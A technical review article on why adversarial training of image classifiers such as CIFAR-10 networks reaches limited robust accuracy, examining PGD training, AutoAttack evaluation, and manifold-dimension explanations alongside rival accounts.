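# Why adversarial training performs poorly: the higher-dimensional manifold explanation and its rivals

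## Adversarial training and what it fails to do

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand inputs altered to make it misclassify them. An attack algorithm alters copies of the training examples to be as damaging as a fixed set of rules allows, and the classifier learns from those copies. This is the standard empirical defence in image recognition, and it partly works. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly, but none once an attacker can change every pixel slightly. The best adversarially trained network still classifies about 74% correctly under the same attack.

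Researchers disagree about why adversarial training recovers much of the accuracy lost to attacks and then stops improving. One geometric explanation is that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, while altered images fill a region of many more dimensions, and a network needs far more data and capacity to be right throughout that region. Other researchers attribute the limit to small errors that high dimensions magnify, a shortage of training data, networks that are too small, a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, or the training procedure. Nearly all the evidence concerns image classifiers. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, call attacks on these classifiers the most common in the literature, although systems for speech recognition, text classification and malware detection are also vulnerable.

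### The objective and one step of training

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, allowed change so that a classifier gets it wrong, though its true class stays the same. The allowed changes make up the threat set, usually all perturbations δ of size at most ε in a stated norm. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, measures the straight-line length of δ, while the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, measures the largest change to any single coordinate. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

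A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point with d = 3,072 coordinates, and the threat set around it is a cube with the same number of dimensions. Although each colour value can change by at most 8, the cube's corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre, about 55 times as far away as the middle of each face.

ε must be small enough that the perturbation doesn't change an image's true class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift each coordinate by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

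The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss by the worst loss within its threat set. For n training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective becomes

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ].

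The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for some example, no permitted perturbation of that example fools the network. This guarantee is strong, but it directly covers only the n training examples.

Neither half has an exact solution for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner one by climbing the loss in small steps. The procedure takes a batch of training images and adds to each a random perturbation from inside its cube. It runs the network on the result, computes the loss against the true label, and differentiates that loss with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The gradient has one entry per coordinate, and in the maximum norm only the signs of the entries matter: if each coordinate may move by at most α, the move that raises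 a linear function most is to shift every coordinate by the full α in the direction of its sign. The update is therefore

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ),

where the clipping returns to the boundary any coordinate that has left the cube. That is the projection in the method's name. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, in units of 1/255, so that a colour value could travel 14 units within a range of 16.

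Once the attack is finished, the procedure evaluates the loss at the final perturbed images, differentiates it with respect to the weights θ, and moves θ a small step against that gradient, as ordinary training does with clean images. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network, so the attacks change slightly as training proceeds. With ten attack steps, now the common choice, one training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

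This weight update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes as the weights do. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the update will lower it if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, because common network layers are not differentiable at some points and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues defended the approximation by experiment. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The adversarial loss on the training images also fell steadily during training. They concede that much larger isolated maxima could still exist, but gradient methods did not find them.

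### How researchers estimate robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat set. Evaluators cannot check every point of a 3,072-dimensional cube for a large network, so they attack each test image and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that stronger attacks can lower.

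The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one cause to the usual loss function. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computed gradient vanishes. PGD uses that gradient to find adversarial examples, so the attack fails and the network looks more robust than it is.

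Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

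Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy. Six years of work raised the best score to 71%, which Peng and colleagues reached in 2023 with a modified architecture and 50 million synthetic training images. As of April 2026, the top entry was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after training on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. It beat the previous record by less than three points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry stands at 42.66%.

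MeanSparse, the second-ranked entry on the CIFAR-10 list, shows why the one-sidedness matters. It adds a filtering operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent improvement. An adaptive attack cut this to 73.10%, below the score of the unmodified network.

A target of 100% accuracy isn't sensible either. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the images AutoAttack produces against their network no longer fit their original label. An adversarial example must, by definition, still fit its original label, but the benchmark counts these images as the network's errors anyway. By that estimate, human performance is near 90%, and the gap to explain is closer to 16 points than 26.

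### The data manifold

A thin wire bent into a curve in the middle of a room illustrates the remaining terms that the geometric explanation needs. The room has three dimensions, so the ambient dimension d is 3. A bead on the wire can only move forwards or backwards, so a single number fixes its position, and the wire's intrinsic dimension k is 1. The codimension, d minus k, is 2, which means there are two independent directions in which one can leave the wire. All the points within a distance ε of the wire form a solid tube around it, called the ε-tube. This tube has three dimensions however thin it is and whatever the dimension of the object inside it.

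The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lies on or near a manifold whose dimension, k, is far smaller than the dimension of the input space, d. Choosing 3,072 colour values at random almost always produces static, not a recognisable image of something like a frog. A photograph of a frog can vary in pose, lighting and background, but only in a limited number of independent ways if it is to remain a photograph of a frog. Nobody can write down the manifold for real photographs, so k has to be estimated from samples.

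An on-manifold perturbation moves the image along the surface to another plausible photograph, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it away from the surface. If k were 30 for CIFAR-10, an illustrative value, 3,042 of the 3,072 independent directions would leave the manifold, and a perturbation in a random direction would have on average only k/d, about 1%, of its squared length along the surface. But attack algorithms do not choose directions at random, so we cannot tell from the number of directions alone whether adversarial examples lie on or off the manifold.

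### Five shortcomings to explain

Almost any of the explanations could account for a robust accuracy of 74%. Behind that figure are five more specific shortcomings of adversarial training, which can be distinguished by experiment. The later sections evaluate each explanation by which of the five it covers.

The most striking failure is the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the perturbed training images completely. Its accuracy on perturbed test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so it had learned a good deal about the classes that carried over to new images, but its robustness did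 not carry over. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same kind of training gave around 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap, and a good explanation should account for why digits are so much easier.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 points. The loss is similar, 7.92 points, for the 41 models with an exact architectural match. These averages mix old and new models, and the current leader's 93.68% is only about one point below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on RobustBench. But the leader is a bigger network and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so this gap understates the loss from robustness. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, Bunzel puts the loss at about 14 points for the ten models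 with an exact match.

Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting. Longer training usually doesn't reduce an ordinary network's test accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

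Protection is also weak outside the trained threat set. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its accuracy holds up to that radius and drops sharply just past it. The drop is partly expected, since the training objective covers only perturbations up to ε. But a person who can read a digit at 0.3 can still read it at a slightly larger value, and the abrupt drop suggests that the network has learned the boundary of the threat set along with the shape of the digits.

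The evidence on changing the norm is less clear. The same MNIST network kept good accuracy against Euclidean perturbations large enough to confuse a human reader, although that test used only PGD and so gives only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench in three norms, claims that this exposes worst-case failures that testing in a single norm misses.

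Finally, more compute improves robust accuracy only slightly. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, took the best at each level of training compute, and found that robust accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, raising 60% to 61.4%. None of these models saw more than a million synthetic images, so the exponent describes one family of training recipes over a hundredfold range of compute and does not necessarily apply to other recipes. Bartoldson and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy with far more data, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a classifier of small images.

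## The argument that adversarial data has a higher dimension

The geometric explanation of why adversarial training performs poorly is that clean data lies on a low-dimensional manifold, adversarial data lies on a higher-dimensional one, and deep networks do well only when the dimension is low. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) summarise it this way in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. If this is right, adversarial training is a much harder learning problem than ordinary training, even though the images look the same to a person.

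Xiao and colleagues credit this explanation to two earlier works that argue different things. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to codimension, because the more directions lead off the data manifold, the more ways there are to construct one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute them to a small error rate combined with a data manifold that is itself high-dimensional. Their test data had a codimension of only 1. The claim that perturbed data takes more examples to learn because it fills more dimensions comes from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, so the explanation depends mainly on their theorems.

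### The decision axis and the ε-tube

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that each class lies on its own manifold and that these manifolds don't touch. Their simplest example has two classes, each a flat k-dimensional sheet, parallel and two units apart. The decision axis is the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes, with no class closer. For the two sheets, it is the flat surface halfway between them. The reach, r, is the shortest distance from the data to the decision axis, so r = 1 in this example.

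No perturbation shorter than r can carry a data point across the decision axis. A classifier with the decision axis as its boundary would therefore classify every perturbed input correctly if ε < r. So a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and the puzzle is why training doesn't find it.

The adversary may start from any point on the manifold, including points missing from the training set, and move up to ε in any direction. A robust classifier must therefore be right throughout the ε-tube. The tube has all d dimensions because it contains a full ball of radius ε around each point of the manifold. Accuracy on natural images depends only on the manifold itself. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that deep learning does so well on natural images because the manifold is much easier to learn than the tube.

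### How densely the training data must cover the manifold

Suppose that every point of the manifold lies within a distance δ of some training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out how small δ must be for each of two learners to be right on the whole tube. The first learner, their model of adversarial training, correctly labels every point within r of a training example and may do anything elsewhere. They assume that the inner maximisation has worked perfectly, at the largest radius for which balls around different classes can't overlap. The second is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example.

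Take any point q in the tube. It lies within ε of its own class's manifold, and the manifold point closest to it lies within δ of a training example. The distance from q to a training example of the right class is therefore at most ε + δ. The ball-based learner is sure to be right if this distance is no more than r, which requires

δ ≤ r − ε.

The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs q to be closer to its own class than to any other. Every other class is at least 2r − ε away from q, so it is enough that ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, or

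δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

Nearest neighbours can therefore work with training examples spaced twice as far apart. These conditions are sufficient on any manifold, though weaker conditions are enough on some.

The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional surface grows as (1/δ)^k, so doubling the spacing greatly reduces it. For the two flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use Pythagoras's theorem to derive the exact conditions δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for the ball-based learner and δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours. The ball-based learner therefore needs (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many examples as nearest neighbours, which is at least 2^(k/2) for any ε up to 1. At k = 20, the ratio is between about a thousand and a million, depending on ε.

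Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as a weakness of adversarial training in high codimension. But the ambient dimension d appears in neither condition, and the ratio depends only on k and ε. The theorem shows that high intrinsic dimension badly hurts the ball-based learner and hurts nearest neighbours less, but not that adding off-manifold directions makes the problem harder.

The advantage of nearest neighbours comes from the shape of the region assigned to each training example. If a point moves straight off a flat sheet, its squared distance to every training example on that sheet grows by the same amount, so the closest example stays the closest. The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), concluded that the balls around training examples cause the inefficiency and replaced them with Voronoi cells. The attack may move a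 training image anywhere within its cell, which is the region closer to that image than to any other training image. The paper claims a significant improvement over the best existing results on MNIST, but only competitive results on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training has the large robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, so a remedy for the main cause should help most there.

### How little of the tube the training balls cover

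The ambient dimension enters when the training balls are no wider than the tube. This is the usual practice, since researchers normally train and test at the same ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two volumes, using the Euclidean norm. The n balls of radius ε around the training examples have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. The tube's volume is at least V, the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, times the volume of a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε, because the tube extends a distance ε in every direction perpendicular to the manifold. (This requires an ε small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself.) Dividing one volume by the other gives

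share of the tube covered ≤ n · (εᵏ / V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a fixed training set, the right-hand side shrinks roughly as (2π/(d − k))^(k/2). It approaches zero as the codimension grows.

A flat 20 by 20 square (k = 2, V = 400) with ε = 1 shows the size of the effect. Balls of radius 1 around about 200 training examples, placed on a grid with spacing √2, cover the whole square. With n = 200, the formula reduces to π/d. Setting the covered share to 1 and solving for n shows that covering the whole tube would take at least 200d/π balls.

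| Ambient dimension d | Largest share of the tube that 200 balls can cover | Fewest balls that could cover the tube |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 640 |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 64,000 |
| 3,072 | 0.10% | 196,000 |

About 200 examples are enough for the square at any d, but the tube needs at least 196,000 when d is the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. The number needed for the tube grows as (d − k)^(k/2), which is polynomial in d but exponential in k.

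In high dimensions, the balls around the training examples cover little of the tube because a ball gets narrower away from its centre. A ball of radius 1 centred on the square covers a disc of radius 1 on the square, but at a distance h from the square it covers only a disc of radius √(1 − h²). Nearly all of the tube's volume lies at distances just below 1, where these discs are tiny. Averaged over the tube, h² is (d − 2)/d, so the average disc has area 2π/d. Each training example has to cover a grid cell of area 2, so the covered share is π/d. The tube's outer layer also matters in practice, because an attacker allowed a perturbation of size ε will usually use all of it.

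The same reasoning shows how much depends on the radius. If the balls are exactly as wide as the tube, no finite number of them centred on the square can cover it, since a point at distance 1 from the square lies in a ball only if there is a training example directly beneath it. But balls of radius √2 around the original 200 examples cover the whole tube, whatever d is, because any point in the tube is at most 1 away from the square, and its nearest point on the square is at most 1 away from an example. If the classes are far enough apart to allow wider balls, increasing the training radius by 41% therefore means that the extra dimensions require no more training examples. The volume theorems establish that training and testing at the same radius leaves no margin. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply just past ε = 0.3, which suggests that real networks get little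 protection beyond the radius they train at.

The result also depends on the norm. The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark uses the maximum norm, in which the balls are cubes. If the 20 by 20 square lies parallel to the coordinate axes, 121 cubes cover both the square and its whole tube at any d, because cubes fit together without gaps and don't get narrower away from the centre. But if a line runs diagonally to all the axes, the number of cubes needed to cover its tube grows at least in proportion to d. Brightening a photograph moves it in a roughly diagonal direction, so real image manifolds probably resemble the diagonal case more than the parallel one. However, the size of the effect can't be determined from the Euclidean theorems.

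### A trade-off between norms

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also use the decision axis to explain why robustness in one norm carries over poorly to another. The axis depends on how one measures distance, so the best boundary against maximum-norm perturbations generally differs from the best boundary against Euclidean ones. They prove this for two classes on concentric spheres. In the Euclidean norm, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the maximum-norm axis, they rest a cube on the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then equally far from both classes in the maximum norm. In high dimensions, a cube's corners are so far from its centre that they touch the outer sphere while the cube is still small, which leaves the centre close to the inner sphere.

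With radii of 1 and 3, the Euclidean boundary is 1 away from both spheres. The centre of each face of the cube is only 0.26 from the inner sphere at d = 100 and 0.05 at d = 3,072, and this distance shrinks as 1/√d. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on such spheres with a method designed for maximum-norm robustness, the networks became less robust to Euclidean attacks as d increased, as the theorem predicts.

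Khoury and Hadfield-Menell apply the result to a dispute about the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues (2018) had attacked the network in other norms. Its accuracy fell to 35% under Euclidean perturbations and to 0% under attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount, which they took as a sign that it had overfitted to the maximum norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network had learned exactly the boundary it was trained to learn. They add that the alternatives Schott and colleagues proposed have the same problem. One model kept 80% accuracy under Euclidean attacks but only 8% under maximum-norm attacks, while a variant kept 77% under maximum-norm attacks and 39% under Euclidean ones.

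The reply explains why the two kinds of robustness can diverge, but it doesn't show that a network must lose as much as this one did. The theorem compares boundaries that are each as robust as possible in one norm. A classifier that needs only moderate robustness in both norms may be able to achieve it.

### Experiments on circles, planes and digits

To test the role of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built datasets in which they could add empty dimensions without changing the data. The first, Circles, consists of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, one for each class, with 1,000 random training points on each. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units without adversarial examples, then attacked it with two methods that use only the direction of the loss gradient, not its size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and the basic iterative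 method (BIM) takes many small ones. Robustness, averaged over 20 retrainings, fell steadily as the codimension increased. The circles stayed densely sampled, so a shortage of data along the manifold can't account for the fall.

They also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The share of perturbations within 10° of perpendicular was 88% at codimension 1, 97% at codimension 10, 96% at codimension 100 and 93% at codimension 500. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold. The measurements are good evidence for this at low codimension, because a random direction would come that close to perpendicular only 11% of the time at codimension 1 and 41% at codimension 10. But a random direction would do so about 92% of the time at codimension 100 and more than 99.9% of the time at codimension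 500. The perturbations at codimension 500 were therefore within 10° of perpendicular less often than random directions would be, so some of them must have been systematically tilted toward the one direction along the circle.

The second dataset, Planes, tests adversarial training. It consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares, two units apart. The training points lie on a grid, and the test points lie at the centres of the grid cells, as far as possible from the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained with PGD at ε = 1. BIM still found adversarial examples at ε below 1, and at smaller and smaller ε as the codimension increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any ε or codimension. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498 made the adversarially trained network more robust, mostly at low codimension, but even with 6,498 points it was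 less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. A flat boundary separates the two squares perfectly, so the network was easily large enough for the task.

Two features of the experiment weaken its support for the volume argument. First, if the grids on the two squares line up, as the description suggests, the nearest-neighbour boundary is exactly the surface halfway between the squares, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could hardly fail. Second, the training attack was weak. In a two-dimensional version of Planes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the trained network's loss gradient was close to zero around the data. Their Euclidean version of PGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, and it drifted sideways and stopped short of the decision boundary, while FGSM and BIM reached it. The network had adapted to a weakness in PGD. The theorems concern a learner that is right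 everywhere inside its training balls, but a network trained against such a weak attack may have been wrong inside them too. Some of the failure on Planes could then be due to poor inner maximisation and have little to do with uncovered volume.

On MNIST the comparison with nearest neighbours is less one-sided. Under BIM attacks, nearest neighbours matched the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues up to ε = 0.3, and at ε = 0.5 their accuracy was still 78% while the network's was 0%. But those attacks were computed against the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then designed an attack on nearest neighbours, which moves a digit away from its closest neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes. It fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier and left the network's answers unchanged. Some of the altered digits began to look like their new class, including one that most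 people would read as an 8 and that the network still classified as a 0 with 91% confidence. Such an image is no longer an adversarial example, so the nearest-neighbour classifier may be more robust than its accuracy under this attack suggests.

They also attacked the network without using gradients, by shifting each test digit towards every other test digit in turn, up to the allowed size, and keeping any shift that changed the network's answer. At ε = 0.3 this cut accuracy to 90.6%, close to the 88.79% achieved by the best gradient-based attack of the time. Directions from one real digit to another were thus nearly as damaging as directions computed from the network's gradients.

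### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the codimension for real images. For CIFAR-10, local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which neighbouring images vary appreciably, gave an intrinsic dimension of 9. Two methods based on the distances between nearest neighbours gave about 28 and 32. For MNIST, with 784 coordinates, the same three methods gave 38, 13 and 15. The estimates for each dataset differ by a factor of about three, and which dataset has the higher dimension depends on the method, but on any of these estimates over 95% of the directions lead off the manifold.

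Haldar and colleagues' theorem concerns ordinary training. They consider a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence on clusters of k-dimensional data in a d-dimensional space, with each cluster shifted by a small random offset in all d coordinates. Each hidden unit's weights split into a part along the data and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part responds only to the cluster's offset and to noise, so on clean data it acts much like an added constant, and ordinary training does little to shrink it. An attacker can exploit it by moving the input in that direction. They prove that such an off-manifold perturbation exists, with high probability, and that its maximum-norm size goes to zero as the codimension grows. If the random offsets are as large as their assumptions allow, this size falls roughly as √(k log d / d). The Euclidean size levels off at a constant that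 depends on k.

To check this on MNIST, they added a grey border to every digit, which increases d without adding information or changing the distance between any two images. As the border widened, the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool ordinarily trained networks shrank and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed with resolution, but networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to maximum-norm attacks. This is weaker evidence, because the same ε on every pixel allows a larger Euclidean perturbation in a larger image. The longest permitted perturbation is five times as long at 320 pixels a side as at 64. The border experiment avoids this problem because it measured perturbations by Euclidean distance.

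In their closing discussion, Haldar and colleagues use the ε-tube to explain the success and the drawback of adversarial training. They treat it as ordinary training on a new dataset of perturbed images. These images fill a d-dimensional region, so the codimension is zero and an attacker has no off-manifold directions to exploit. But a representative sample of a d-dimensional region requires many more observations, which would explain why adversarial training needs so much data.

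The argument is offered as an interpretation, without proof or testing. It describes a benefit and a drawback but doesn't specify the size of either, so it would fit a robust accuracy of 20% as well as one of 74%. The reasoning also has a gap, because the set of all permitted perturbed images has dimension d, but training never uses that whole set. At any given moment, the attack turns each training image into one perturbed image. If it moved every point of a k-dimensional manifold smoothly in this way, the result would have dimension at most k. The perturbed data spreads into more dimensions only as the network changes and the attacks change with it.

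### Comparing the bound with real networks

The lower bound on the number of training balls can be evaluated at dimensions like those of real images. For a flat k-dimensional cube with sides L times as long as ε, it is

n ≥ π^(−k/2) · Γ(d/2 + 1) / Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) · Lᵏ.

At d = 3,072 and k = 20, near the middle of the estimates for CIFAR-10, the bound is about 10²⁷ · L²⁰. Two photographs of frogs differ by much more than ε, so L should be greater than 1 and the true number larger still. The bound rises steeply with k, from about 10¹² · L⁹ at k = 9 to about 10⁴³ · L³² at k = 32. At k = 20, the balls around CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cover less than one part in 10²² of the tube.

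Adversarially trained networks are robust at a great many points outside those balls. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, a network of moderate size classified 50.18% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, and a small network reached 95.51% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The 74% on RobustBench, under the stronger AutoAttack, is further evidence. If the networks behaved arbitrarily outside the balls, an attacker could find an adversarial example near practically every test image, and robust accuracy would be close to zero. The networks generalise from the balls to the space between them, and a theorem about a learner that does not generalise can't predict how well they do it.

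In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theory, nearest-neighbour classifiers show that the tube's higher dimension is not an obstacle in itself. Given enough examples to cover the manifold, they classify the whole tube correctly, because giving each unfamiliar input the label of its closest training example suits the geometry. The number of examples needed depends on the manifold's dimension, k, and not on the dimension of the surrounding space, d. Success on the tube therefore depends on how a learner extends its labels beyond the training data, and the theorems leave open how a deep network does this.

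Of the five shortcomings of adversarial training, the argument best explains the robust generalisation gap. It shows how a network can correctly classify every permitted perturbation of its training images and still misclassify perturbed test images, though it doesn't explain why the gap on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points. The much smaller gap on MNIST is harder to explain. At d = 784 and k = 14 the bound is still more than 10¹⁴ · L¹⁴, far above the 60,000 training digits, yet networks trained on those digits generalise well. The argument also fits the weak protection outside the threat set, since the ball-based learner has no guarantee past its training radius, and the trade-off between norms is a further reason for that weakness. Slow gains from more compute and data would be expected if halving the spacing between examples takes 2ᵏ times as many of them, about a million times as many at k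 = 20.

The argument doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy. As long as ε is smaller than the reach, the decision axis separates the classes correctly both on the manifold and on the tube, so a perfect learner would lose no clean accuracy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell find an unavoidable loss if ε is so large that the tubes of two classes overlap. The best possible accuracy on the combined tube is then 1 minus half the overlapping share of its volume. But this limits robust accuracy, and clean accuracy falls only if the classifier misclassifies some natural images in order to classify more perturbed ones correctly. The argument doesn't explain robust overfitting either, because the training balls cover the same share of the tube after the first pass through the data as after the two-hundredth.

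## Measuring the dimension of what a classifier accepts

The covering theorems cannot predict how a network labels inputs far from its training examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a trained network confidently assigns to a class and estimated how many dimensions those images span. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they span nearly all 3,072 input dimensions, whereas photographs of the same class span 10 or 20. They call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and they argue that it is the origin of adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats fill almost the whole input space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to one of them.

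This version of the geometric explanation concerns the model, not the data. It predicts that networks will become robust only when the dimension of the set of inputs they accept falls towards that of natural images.

### Sampling a perceptual manifold

A network's perceptual manifold for a class c is the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with confidence above a threshold p₀:

{ x in [0, 1]^d : p(c | x) > p₀ }.

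Salvatore and colleagues usually set p₀ to 0.9. Here, "perceptual manifold" means a set of images. In the older neuroscience sense, used in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017), it means the responses of a population of neurons to one object as its position, size or lighting changes.

To draw a sample, the procedure starts from an image of noise, with every colour value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. It then raises the log-probability of class c in small steps, much as PGD raises the loss, until the network's confidence passes 0.9. Unlike PGD, it can move any distance from the starting image, as long as the colour values stay between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million samples per class.

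### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio summarises how evenly the samples spread out. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their jth principal direction, which is the jth eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, then

participation ratio = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If the three eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 1, 0 and 0, it is 1. If they are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, even though the samples vary in all three directions.

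The participation ratio differs from intrinsic dimension. For example, a wire that winds through every part of a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio near 3. A solid cigar has an intrinsic dimension of 3 but a participation ratio near 1.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the intrinsic dimension. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of samples within distance r grows as rᵐ, so when m is large the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. If the samples are locally uniform, the probability that the ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−m). The median ratio is 2 on a line but only 1.035 on a 20-dimensional surface. The method finds the m that best fits the observed ratios.

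The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with m, and with too few it underestimates the dimension. For perceptual manifolds, the estimates were still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

### The dimension of natural images

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of several image datasets with a related method, which uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. The estimates rise as the number of neighbours increases from 3 to 20, so they are given as ranges.

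| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator with only ten inputs free to vary, so the true dimension could not exceed 10. The estimates settled around 10. They rejected the two-nearest-neighbour method because it gave unreasonable values for some natural and synthetic images in preliminary tests. However, Salvatore and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 and got between 20 and 24 for a single class, which is within the range in the table.

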